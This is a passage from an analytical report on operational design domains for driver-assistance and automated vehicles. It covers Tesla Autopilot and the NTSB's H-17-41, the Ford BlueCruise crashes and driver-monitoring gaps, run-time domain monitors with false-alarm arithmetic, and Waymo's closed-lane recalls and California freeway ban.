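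The NTSB's argument has a weakness too, because it relies on crashes. Crashes show that some drivers choose badly, but not how many choose well or how many crashes a road limit would prevent. Estimating that would require knowing how many miles people drive using Autopilot on each type of road. The NTSB was aware of the problem, and in the Williston report it also recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles that vehicles travel with such systems on.

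Even without those figures, the case for a road limit is fairly strong. The software already used road data to cap the car's speed, so a limit based on the same data would not have needed new sensors. A driver on an excluded road would only have lost a convenience. The main difficulty is that H-17-41 refers to the conditions the maker designed the system for, which the maker itself decides. A company could comply by declaring that its system is for all roads, but it would then have to defend its claim to have designed the system to cope with crossing trucks.

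### The 2023 recall

NHTSA later changed its view of Autopilot. It opened a new investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles, and expanded it in June 2022. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups. The last column of the table describes what a limit based on road type could have done about each group.

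| What happened | Crashes | What a road-type limit could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 | Prevented some of those on roads with junctions, but not collisions with vehicles stopped on a motorway |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 | Little, because a road map does not show that the road is wet |
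| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | Prevented some of those away from limited-access roads |

In the second group, some drivers used Autopilot on slippery roads, against Tesla's recommendations. They were outside the declared boundary even if they were on a motorway. To enforce that part of the boundary, the car would have to measure how slippery the road is, which is much harder than looking up its type.

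Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement at the time, so the criteria were too easy to meet.

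NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with such a permissive system. One crash it examined was very similar to the one in Williston seven years earlier. In July 2023, near Warrenton, Virginia, a Tesla Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. This crash was also fatal, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it.

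NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" had apparently played a role. In its enforcement guidance, NHTSA tells manufacturers to account for any misuse they could have foreseen, so a warning in the manual is not enough if they can expect people to disregard it. According to the NTSB, NHTSA defines misuse as a deliberate choice by someone who understands the system's limits. A driver who had never opened the manual would therefore be making a mistake rather than misusing the system.

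Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, Digital Dealer reported, but it agreed to a voluntary recall. Recall 23V-838, filed on 12 December 2023, covered 2,031,220 cars. The remedy was a software update that, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, made the visual alerts more prominent and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update also added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, used it outside controlled-access highways, or approached traffic controls.

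The extra checks outside controlled-access highways make sense only if drivers can still use Autosteer there. As in 2016, Tesla responded to use outside these highways by supervising the driver more closely. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, had the update by the end of 2025.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a review the same day of whether the remedy was adequate. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, and the review also covers the use of Autopilot in environments it is not designed for. According to Tesla, part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and let the driver easily reverse it. That part was barely more binding than the manual because both depended on the driver's cooperation.

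NHTSA's early tests were not encouraging either. With the camera obscured, its testers could find no difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes are weaker evidence because they show only that the update did not prevent every crash of this kind. Without knowing how far the updated cars had driven, we cannot tell whether such crashes had become rarer.

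### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts can make a carmaker pay for a crash, which the NTSB cannot do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend. Tesla says it designed Autosteer for roads without intersections.

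In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable, with 33% of the fault according to 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site. The jury awarded $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

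Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that references to Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The case is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In July 2026, the Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief urging the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". 凤凰网科技 reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The cut would reduce total damages from $243 million to about $172 million.

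Even if the verdict survives, Tesla could pay the damages without adding a road limit to its software. The jury also heard about more than the choice of road, so its decision is not a ruling that a car must enforce its own domain. But the verdict shows that a manufacturer can be liable for a crash even when the driver was plainly not watching the road. If "non-standard" means that other carmakers do not limit where their systems work, the term hardly fits a road limit, since Ford already geofences its hands-free system to selected highways.

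### H-17-41 today

By February 2021, the NTSB had rated Tesla's response to recommendation H-17-41 "unacceptable" and the other five carmakers' responses "acceptable". The recommendation remained open for all six, and an "acceptable" rating did not necessarily mean that a carmaker had finished its safeguard.

In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Musk that Tesla had still not responded to the 2017 recommendations. Tesla had already told the agency, however, that domain limits did not apply to Level 2. The NTSB said Tesla was the only carmaker that had not responded, according to InsideEVs. Homendy also criticised Tesla for letting customers test its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads before fixing the design shortcomings behind three fatal crashes, Krisher reported.

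The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists H-17-41 but gives no separate status for Tesla. The closing date in the entry, 15 September 2024, appears to apply only to H-17-43, in which the NTSB asked two trade associations to tell their members how important such safeguards are.

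## Boundaries the vehicle enforces itself

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but a geofence limits hands-free driving to roads that Ford has approved. The NTSB asked six other carmakers for this kind of geofence in safety recommendation H-17-41. In early 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode on approved roads hit stationary vehicles, and three people died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), report HIR-26-02, praises the geofence but finds serious deficiencies in the system.

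### How the geofence works

The geofence begins with a list of roads, which Ford calls Blue Zones. All are limited-access highways that must meet requirements for lane width and curvature. Another company supplies the detailed digital map that covers them. BlueCruise works on 97% of the US and Canadian highways that have no intersections or traffic signals, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford's BlueCruise following fatal crashes*.

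The car uses satellite positioning and the map to check whether it is on one of these roads. Before it starts hands-free mode, it also checks that it detects lane markings on both sides, that it is in the centre of its lane, and that the driver is looking ahead with their hands on the wheel. Once the mode is on, the driver may let go, but the other conditions must continue to hold.

When the car can no longer drive hands-free, it can fall back to a hands-required mode, in which it still steers but the driver must hold the wheel. It does so automatically, for example, if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. On the San Antonio trip, the car switched to this mode twice within about ten minutes. Each time it displayed an alert, and the driver had hands on the wheel within two seconds.

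| | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Approved limited-access highways | Most roads with suitable lane markings |
| Top cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |
| How the car checks the driver | Direction of gaze | Direction of gaze and force on the steering wheel |

The geofence therefore limits where drivers can let go of the wheel, but not where the car can steer itself. On a road like Highway 27A near Williston, a Ford should not allow hands-free driving, but it could still steer in hands-required mode. The NTSB warns that this mode could be used in unsuitable conditions and calls its top speed "clearly excessive", although neither contributed to the two crashes.

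Tesla kept Autosteer available outside controlled-access highways even after the 2023 recall. Drivers are supposed to hold the wheel while using it, so its closest equivalent is Ford's hands-required mode, which also works on roads with junctions. Ford enforces a road limit on the riskier of its two modes and relies on supervising the driver in the other.

We can't tell from crash reports which approach is safer. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, and Tesla reported 2,439. However, Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars sent back, while Ford's data programmes were not built to detect crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. A company that learns of crashes this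 way will probably miss some, and the totals don't account for how far each company's cars drove.

### Two crashes on approved roads

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the speed limit is 70. The road was dry, straight and lit. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane. The NTSB could not establish why, although the Honda's driver had a very high blood alcohol level. The Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

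Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai without braking, and both of the other drivers died. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, and she was probably using her phone.

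Both cars were inside the area the geofence allowed, so a stricter position check would have made no difference. The NTSB identifies the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash and links it to overreliance on the automation. It also lists aspects of the Fords' design as contributing factors.

### What the geofence did not cover

The most important gap is that, above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. (Automotive Dive, citing NHTSA, puts the threshold at 62 mph.) Ford designed it this way because at long range the sensors can mistake a bridge or a sign for a stopped car, and braking hard in response could cause a crash. The owner's manual does not mention the cut-off.

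Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, has no such cut-off, but it acts only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. In the Philadelphia crash, the sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking requires 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

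Hands-free mode works at night and at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, a car could be well inside its enforced boundary while avoiding a stopped vehicle depended almost entirely on the driver noticing it. Vehicles can still break down on limited-access highways, even though trucks don't cross them.

Ford could narrow this gap with a lower speed limit for hands-free mode, especially after dark, since the car can easily check its speed and the time. A limit of 65 mph would make the feature less useful, because the car would be slower than much of the traffic on a road like Interstate 10. It also would not guarantee safety, because the cruise control would still have to recognise the obstacle. When Ford built these cars, the leading test programmes tried automatic braking against stopped vehicles at no more than about 50 mph.

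The alternative is better braking. A federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require automatic braking to activate for stationary vehicles at up to 90 mph, including at night. In an NTSB example, a car travelling at 74 mph starts to brake 146 feet from a stopped vehicle. It would still hit it, but at about 39 mph, and the risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from roughly 76% to less than 1%.

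The second gap was the work zone. Roadworks alone do not make BlueCruise switch off, although closed or narrowed lanes usually interrupt it. In Philadelphia, the road was approved and the markings were clear. The lanes had shrunk from 12 feet to 11 and the curve had changed, but both remained within Ford's limits. The speed limit had dropped, but the car's map, the latest available, still gave it as 55 mph. There was also much less room to avoid obstacles. The car did not lower its speed or alert the driver sooner to account for these changes.

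Speed was the third gap. Ford sells a version of cruise control that follows the posted limit, which it reads from road signs and the map, but drivers can use BlueCruise without this function or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB concludes that the function was off in Philadelphia, because the car was going 27 mph over the limit and the camera should have read the signs. This is likely but not certain, because the car doesn't record whether the function is on or which limit it has detected. If the camera had missed the signs, the function could have used the map's limit of 55 mph and allowed up to 75.

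Even if the function had been on and had read the signs correctly, it could have allowed 65 mph, with a tolerance of 20 mph over the limit. The driver had a clear view of the Hyundai's position from 524 feet away, if no traffic was in the way. Covering that distance takes about 5 seconds at 71 mph, 5.5 seconds at 65, and 7.9 seconds at 45, so holding her to 65 would have given her about half a second more.

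Drivers can also turn off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. Neither driver had done so, but it is odd that Ford allows this, since hands-free driving is unavailable when a lane line is missing. The NTSB recommended that Ford require automatic emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise and set speed tolerances that suit the system's abilities and the complexity of the road.

The two Fords were running the first version of BlueCruise. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that, according to the NTSB, even the latest versions would not have prevented the crashes. NHTSA has been investigating separately, and its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) mentions four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, including the two fatal ones.

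### How both drivers passed as attentive

An attentive driver could probably have avoided at least the San Antonio crash, as the driver of a car ahead did by changing lanes. BlueCruise is supposed to make sure the driver is watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, instruments, central screen or footwell. The system counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen.

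If the driver looks away for five straight seconds, the car alerts them. If they still don't look back, the alerts escalate, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

The weakness was that a 0.2-second look at the road was normally enough to reset the count to zero. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2, spending 96% of the trip looking elsewhere without receiving an alert. At 75 mph, the car travels about 540 feet each time the driver looks away for that long.

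The San Antonio driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road in between for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

Such short glances help little when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), who showed people brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time, and a stopped car on a quiet interstate is even rarer than the hazards in those clips.

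Euro NCAP, a European body that rates car safety, sets a stricter test for its top ratings. The system must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded this limit. But another alert may not have saved anyone, because he had already received two in those 30 seconds. The second came eight seconds before impact, when the Honda was in view, and he went back to the screen after it.

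The system failed differently in the Philadelphia crash. For the last five seconds before impact, it recorded the driver's gaze as directed at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. The camera's only picture of her, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her facing forward and holding a dark rectangular object, apparently a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

To find out whether a phone could fool the system, the NTSB put a test driver in a stationary Mach-E at a Ford facility, seated as she had been. He looked at a phone held above the wheel, first horizontally and then vertically, and both times the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, the system correctly classified this as a look at the instruments. The test used only one driver, but the explanation is simple. The camera points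 at the driver's face, so it can measure where the eyes are pointing but can't see an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

The system also could not have detected that she was drunk, even with a perfect measurement of her gaze, because Ford designed it to detect only distraction.

### How people use Level 2 systems

The NTSB also draws on research into how people use these systems, since two drivers are not much evidence about drivers in general. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, studied regular users of Level 2 systems from three carmakers. The share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one maker to 52% for another. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things other than driving. The study relies on self-reports, and different makers may attract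 different kinds of driver, so the system's design may not account for the whole gap. Still, a fourfold difference suggests that some owners have not understood that a Level 2 system needs constant supervision.

Mueller and colleagues (2025) observed people driving on real roads with a system that required hands on the wheel. On average, drivers triggered the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers also adapted to the warnings. Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, says they learned the sequence of warnings and used the gaps between them for other activities. If so, the warning has become a cue to touch the wheel, and the number of warnings is a poor measure of how well the safeguard works or how closely drivers are watching the road.

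More capable automation can make this worse. In a field trial that the NTSB cites, drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a newer system than with the same maker's earlier one, which steered for shorter periods without interruption. Another study found that drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with the car, although the car then holds its lane less precisely. Homendy avoids automatic lane-centring in her own car because "I will get distracted," but she does use adaptive cruise control.

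Better instructions probably wouldn't solve this. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and the NTSB found that he understood the system. His long experience with the system may even have contributed, by leading him to trust it.

### Whether an attentive driver is part of the domain

BlueCruise already requires the driver's gaze to start and keep running, much as it requires lane markings. An operational design domain could go further and list "an attentive driver" as a condition. J3016 leaves some room for this, because its list of operating conditions is open-ended, and no maker designs a Level 2 system to work with a driver who is reading messages.

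The main advantage is that the maker would have to set a measurable limit for driver attention and test it in combination with other conditions. For example, the domain could allow the driver to look away for three seconds on an empty road in daylight but only one second in a work zone at night, whereas Ford's five-second limit applied everywhere.

One objection to adding the driver to the domain is that J3016 already covers the driver through the level of automation, so the addition would repeat that requirement and blur the distinction between who drives and where.

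A Level 2 car can respond to most lapsed conditions by handing control back to the driver, but if the driver has stopped paying attention, nobody is ready to take over. Switching off the automated steering would then be dangerous. Ford's last resort, slowing the car to 6 mph or stopping it, is also dangerous, at least on a fast road at night, where another Ford may fail to detect the slow or stopped car.

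The most serious risk is that carmakers will use the condition to excuse crashes. If the domain requires "an attentive driver" and the car does not check attention properly, its maker can describe every crash with a distracted driver as use outside the domain. Both 2024 crashes would then count as the drivers' failure to meet a condition, even though the cars had classified both drivers as attentive.

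On balance, the operational design domain should include driver attention if the maker has to enforce it and state what the car measures, such as "eyes directed at the windscreen for at least 20 of the last 30 seconds". An inspector can test this condition and see its weaknesses. For example, someone looking at a phone above the wheel might satisfy it. The other limits, especially on speed, should therefore allow for a driver who meets the condition but isn't watching the road.

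## Detecting that conditions have left the domain

In the Philadelphia work zone, the Ford did not slow down, but a sober driver watching the road could have. A driverless taxi has nobody watching the road, so its software has to detect when the surroundings change and respond. A component called the run-time monitor checks during the trip whether the conditions, or the sensor inputs, are still within the domain.

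### From measurement to response

The monitor repeatedly estimates the current conditions, *c*, from sensors, maps and clocks, and checks whether they are in the permitted set, *D*. It then predicts whether they will still be in *D* a little later. If they won't be, the vehicle has to slow down, hand over to a person or reach a minimal risk condition.

Checking whether *c* is in *D* is difficult because measurements are uncertain and weather fluctuates. Suppose the limit is 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour and the rain sensor can be wrong by 0.5. If the alarm is set at 2.5, the car may already be driving in rain of 3.0 when it goes off. Setting the alarm at 2.0 avoids this but sometimes stops the feature when the rain is within the limit. Rain that hovers around the alarm level would also make the feature switch off and on every few minutes. Engineers can prevent this by using two thresholds,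 so that the feature stops at 2.0, for example, and resumes only after ten minutes below 1.5.

The monitor has to predict a domain exit because every response takes time. In the earlier example, the motorway feature is driving at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second. If it gives the person in the driver's seat ten seconds to take over, the car covers 250 metres in that time. If nobody responds, a gentle stop at 2.5 metres per second squared takes another 25² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 125 metres. The monitor therefore has to predict the exit 375 metres before the car reaches the boundary.

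The car can easily predict when the motorway will end, because the end is on the map, and sunset is just as predictable. But it may not detect a row of cones until they are 150 metres away, which leaves six seconds at 25 metres per second. It can still stop gently if it brakes at once, without waiting for a person. It also can't wait long to make sure that they are cones. After four seconds only 50 metres remain, and the car has to brake at 6.25 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop.

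A car that has left its domain can sometimes return by slowing down, because speed is one of the domain's attributes. The motorway feature's domain excludes speeds above 60 km/h in light rain and low light. If light rain starts at dusk while the car is doing 85 km/h, the car leaves its domain and can return by slowing to 60. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that similarly reduce what the vehicle does as it approaches a limit, before normal driving becomes unsafe. Its review of recent research concludes that engineers should not treat a vehicle after a fault as simply working or not working.

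### When stopping is dangerous

If slowing down is not enough and nobody can take over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) calls this "a lower risk condition", which is accurate because some risk remains. A car stopped on a wide hard shoulder at noon is fairly safe, but one stopped in the centre lane of an interstate at night is the kind of obstacle that the Ford in San Antonio hit. Level crossings, tunnels and roads with rising water are also bad places to stop.

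The car therefore has to choose where and when to stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* reports that Lee and colleagues (2024) showed that both the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affect safety after a fault. Suppose the car is using its motorway feature and enters fog two kilometres before an exit. If it stops in its lane, it is no longer driving in fog, but drivers behind may not see it. If it continues to the exit at 60 km/h, it drives outside its domain for two minutes. Continuing may well be safer, although it breaks the rule that the car should operate only within its domain.

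Bad weather makes this choice harder because it affects everyone on the road. The fog that takes the car out of its domain also hides the stopped car from other drivers. If a company has fifty cars running the same software in that fog, they may all stop at about the same time.

### Checking the conditions or checking the inputs

One kind of monitor checks the listed attributes directly. It compares the car's position with the map, reads the clock and the rain sensor, and applies the limits as written. Its main advantage is that an alarm comes with a reason, such as "rain above 2.5 millimetres an hour". Its main weakness is that it can check only the attributes on the list.

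The other kind uses out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the model's training data. In one common method, a neural network converts each camera image into a list of numbers, called features, that it uses to recognise objects. The developer records the features of the training images. On the road, the detector measures the distance from each new image's features to the nearest recorded ones, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

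The developer can set that threshold using ordinary images held back from training. If 99% of them fall below a certain distance, a threshold at that distance will give false alarms on about 1% of ordinary images. The developer cannot set the share of unusual images caught as reliably, because the detector has to be tested on some unusual images and the result depends on which ones. For example, a detector that catches 95% of snow scenes might catch very few scenes with cones.

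The two kinds of monitor can disagree in both directions, as the motorway feature illustrates.

| | Inputs resemble the training data | Inputs do not resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions inside the domain | Ordinary traffic on a dry motorway | A lorry carrying an aircraft fuselage on a dry motorway |
| Conditions outside the domain | The same ordinary traffic, with the car at 100 km/h | Heavy snow, if the training data contained none |

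When the lorry appears, the direct check raises no alarm because every listed attribute is within its limits. A detector that looks for unusual images can also miss conditions outside the domain. At 100 km/h, the car is over its limit of 90, but a single camera image looks much the same at either speed. Highway 27A near Williston looked much like a motorway, so a detector trained on motorways might not have flagged pictures of it. The detector can also miss snow, since a developer may train a model on snow scenes long before it has tested the car enough to allow driving in snow.

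*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-assisted aircraft landing, notes the same mismatch between the limits of a system and the limits of its data. It describes one attempt to resolve this by translating a landing system's domain into requirements on the images. For instance, a limit on the distance to the runway could become a limit on how large the runway appears in the image. This can work only for attributes with a visible effect.

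The paper also points out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the operating domain. This is a problem for the direct check, which needs a specification and would miss the firefighting foam that no taxonomy mentioned. An out-of-distribution detector might catch the foam because it does not need the foam to be listed.

However, a large distance is not enough to identify its cause. A foam-covered road, a new style of billboard and a smear on the lens could all produce the same distance, but the car should slow down for the foam, ignore the billboard and clean the lens.

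### Shrinking the domain when a component degrades

Direct checks against a fixed domain can also miss a drop in what the system can handle. In the earlier example, the car with a dirty lens could cope with only 4 millimetres of rain an hour, but rain of 6 millimetres an hour passed the check because the declared limit was 10.

Colwell and colleagues proposed a remedy in *An automated vehicle safety concept based on runtime restriction of the operational design domain* (2018). When a component degrades, the vehicle shrinks its own domain while it is driving. They call the smaller domain a restricted operational domain. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020), whose authors' earlier work had motivated the proposal, describes how it operates:

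1. Health monitors check the vehicle's components.
2. A manager uses their readings to work out the current restrictions on the domain.
3. A domain monitor determines whether the vehicle is operating within those restrictions.
4. A supervisor selects an operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

In the dirty-lens example, a health monitor detects the loss of contrast and the manager lowers the rain limit from 10 millimetres to 4. The domain monitor then finds that the 6 millimetres of rain is over the limit, and the supervisor slows or stops the car.

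Restricting the domain can also keep a car moving when it would otherwise have to stop. Suppose the motorway feature loses its radar, and its maker has established that the feature can operate without radar in dry weather at up to 60 km/h. The domain shrinks from the original 24 combinations to 6 (one kind of weather, two levels of light, one speed band and three traffic densities). On a dry day, the car can slow down and continue to a garage, which is probably safer than stopping on the motorway.

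The maker has to work out these smaller domains in advance, and there may be many. A car with ten components that can degrade has ten single faults and 45 possible pairs. The scheme also fails if the health monitor misses a fault, such as a film of salt on the lens that affects the picture only when the sun is low. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* recommends that a vehicle be able both to adapt its driving decisions to its remaining abilities and to use a separate fallback layer.

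### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the car is rarely outside its domain. Suppose, for illustration, that conditions are outside the domain in one minute per thousand, and that the monitor catches 95% of those minutes and raises false alarms in 1% of the others.

In a million minutes of driving, 1,000 are outside the domain. The monitor catches 950 of them and misses 50. Of the 999,000 minutes inside the domain, 1% is 9,990, so there are 9,990 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

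950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

and the car drives through one undetected outside minute in every 20,000 minutes of driving. A taxi on the road for ten hours a day would have about six false alarms a day and one missed minute every 33 days. A fleet of a thousand such taxis would have about 6,000 false alarms and 30 missed minutes every day.

The maker can reduce the false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the monitor raises an alarm, but the monitor then misses more departures from the domain. A more sensitive threshold has the opposite effect. The catch rates and false-alarm rates in this table are again illustrative.

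| Threshold | Outside minutes caught | False alarms in inside minutes | Alarms that are real | Undetected outside minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 99% | 5% | 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Original | 95% | 1% | 9% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Stricter | 70% | 0.1% | 41% | 1 in 3,300 |

The best threshold depends on what the car does when the alarm sounds. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *H* the expected harm from driving on when conditions really are outside the domain, and *S* the expected harm from stopping. If driving on after a false alarm adds no risk, stopping is better when *H* > *S*/*p*. This requires *H* to be at least 11.5 times *S* at the original threshold, but only 2.4 times *S* at the stricter one. A sensitive threshold makes sense if the car first slows down only a little, since that does little harm, but it could cause more harm than it prevents if the car stops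 in a live lane.

Laboratory scores can make a detector look more practical than it is. Researchers often score out-of-distribution detectors by choosing the threshold that lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass, then counting how many unusual inputs also pass. The other 5% of ordinary inputs set off false alarms. If only one input in a thousand is unusual, about 2% of the alarms at this threshold would be correct, even if the detector caught every unusual input.

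A maker could reduce false alarms by having the car respond only when a direct check and an out-of-distribution detector both raise an alarm. If each has the original 95% and 1% rates and their errors are independent, about 90% of the combined alarms are real, and the car still catches 90% of outside minutes. However, the errors are unlikely to be independent if both monitors use the same camera. Requiring agreement also prevents one monitor from making up for what the other misses. The car would not respond to the foam, which triggers only the detector, or to the excessive speed, which triggers only the direct check.

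Another weakness of the arithmetic is that it treats each minute as a separate chance to succeed or fail. A monitor that misses 5% of the minutes a car spends outside the domain might miss scattered minutes during a snowstorm, which would do little harm because it would catch the next minute. Or it might miss every minute in one kind of roadworks, and then every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

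### Waymo and the closed lanes

This seems to have happened to Waymo, whose robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. Public documents don't make clear whether Waymo's declared domain excludes such lanes, but its cars were not supposed to drive in them.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing by Waymo, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

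Waymo gave two causes, which may have overlapped, for the May events. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A better detector would help only with the first cause. If a car recognises the cones but still drives between them to avoid another hazard, the fault is in how it weighs the hazards.

Waymo paused freeway rides again in May, this time in several US markets, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. It also recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a driver. Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June. According to the July version, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and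 slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down unnecessarily has minor consequences, so the system can tolerate many false alarms.

Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones more reliably and to allow more help from remote staff if a car entered one. Planned closures are the easier case because they are known in advance. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June, and all the cars had the new software by 29 June.

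Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

The six events in April and the seven in May bring the total to at least 24. The cars' catch rate can't be calculated from that total because Waymo's filings don't include the number of closures its cars avoided. Twenty-four misses would be 5% of 480 closures but only 0.1% of 24,000. The timing of the misses is more informative, because five happened on one day and seven on another, as one would expect if every car that reaches a particular closure, or a particular kind of closure, misses it.

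### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways from 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The department cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame and another that apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

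By 17 November, Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, it filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

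Waymo's cars do not reliably detect whether the lane ahead is closed, but they can easily check against a map whether they are on a freeway. The ban therefore excludes all freeways rather than only closed freeway lanes. As a result, Waymo loses every freeway trip, including the great majority that would have met no closure.

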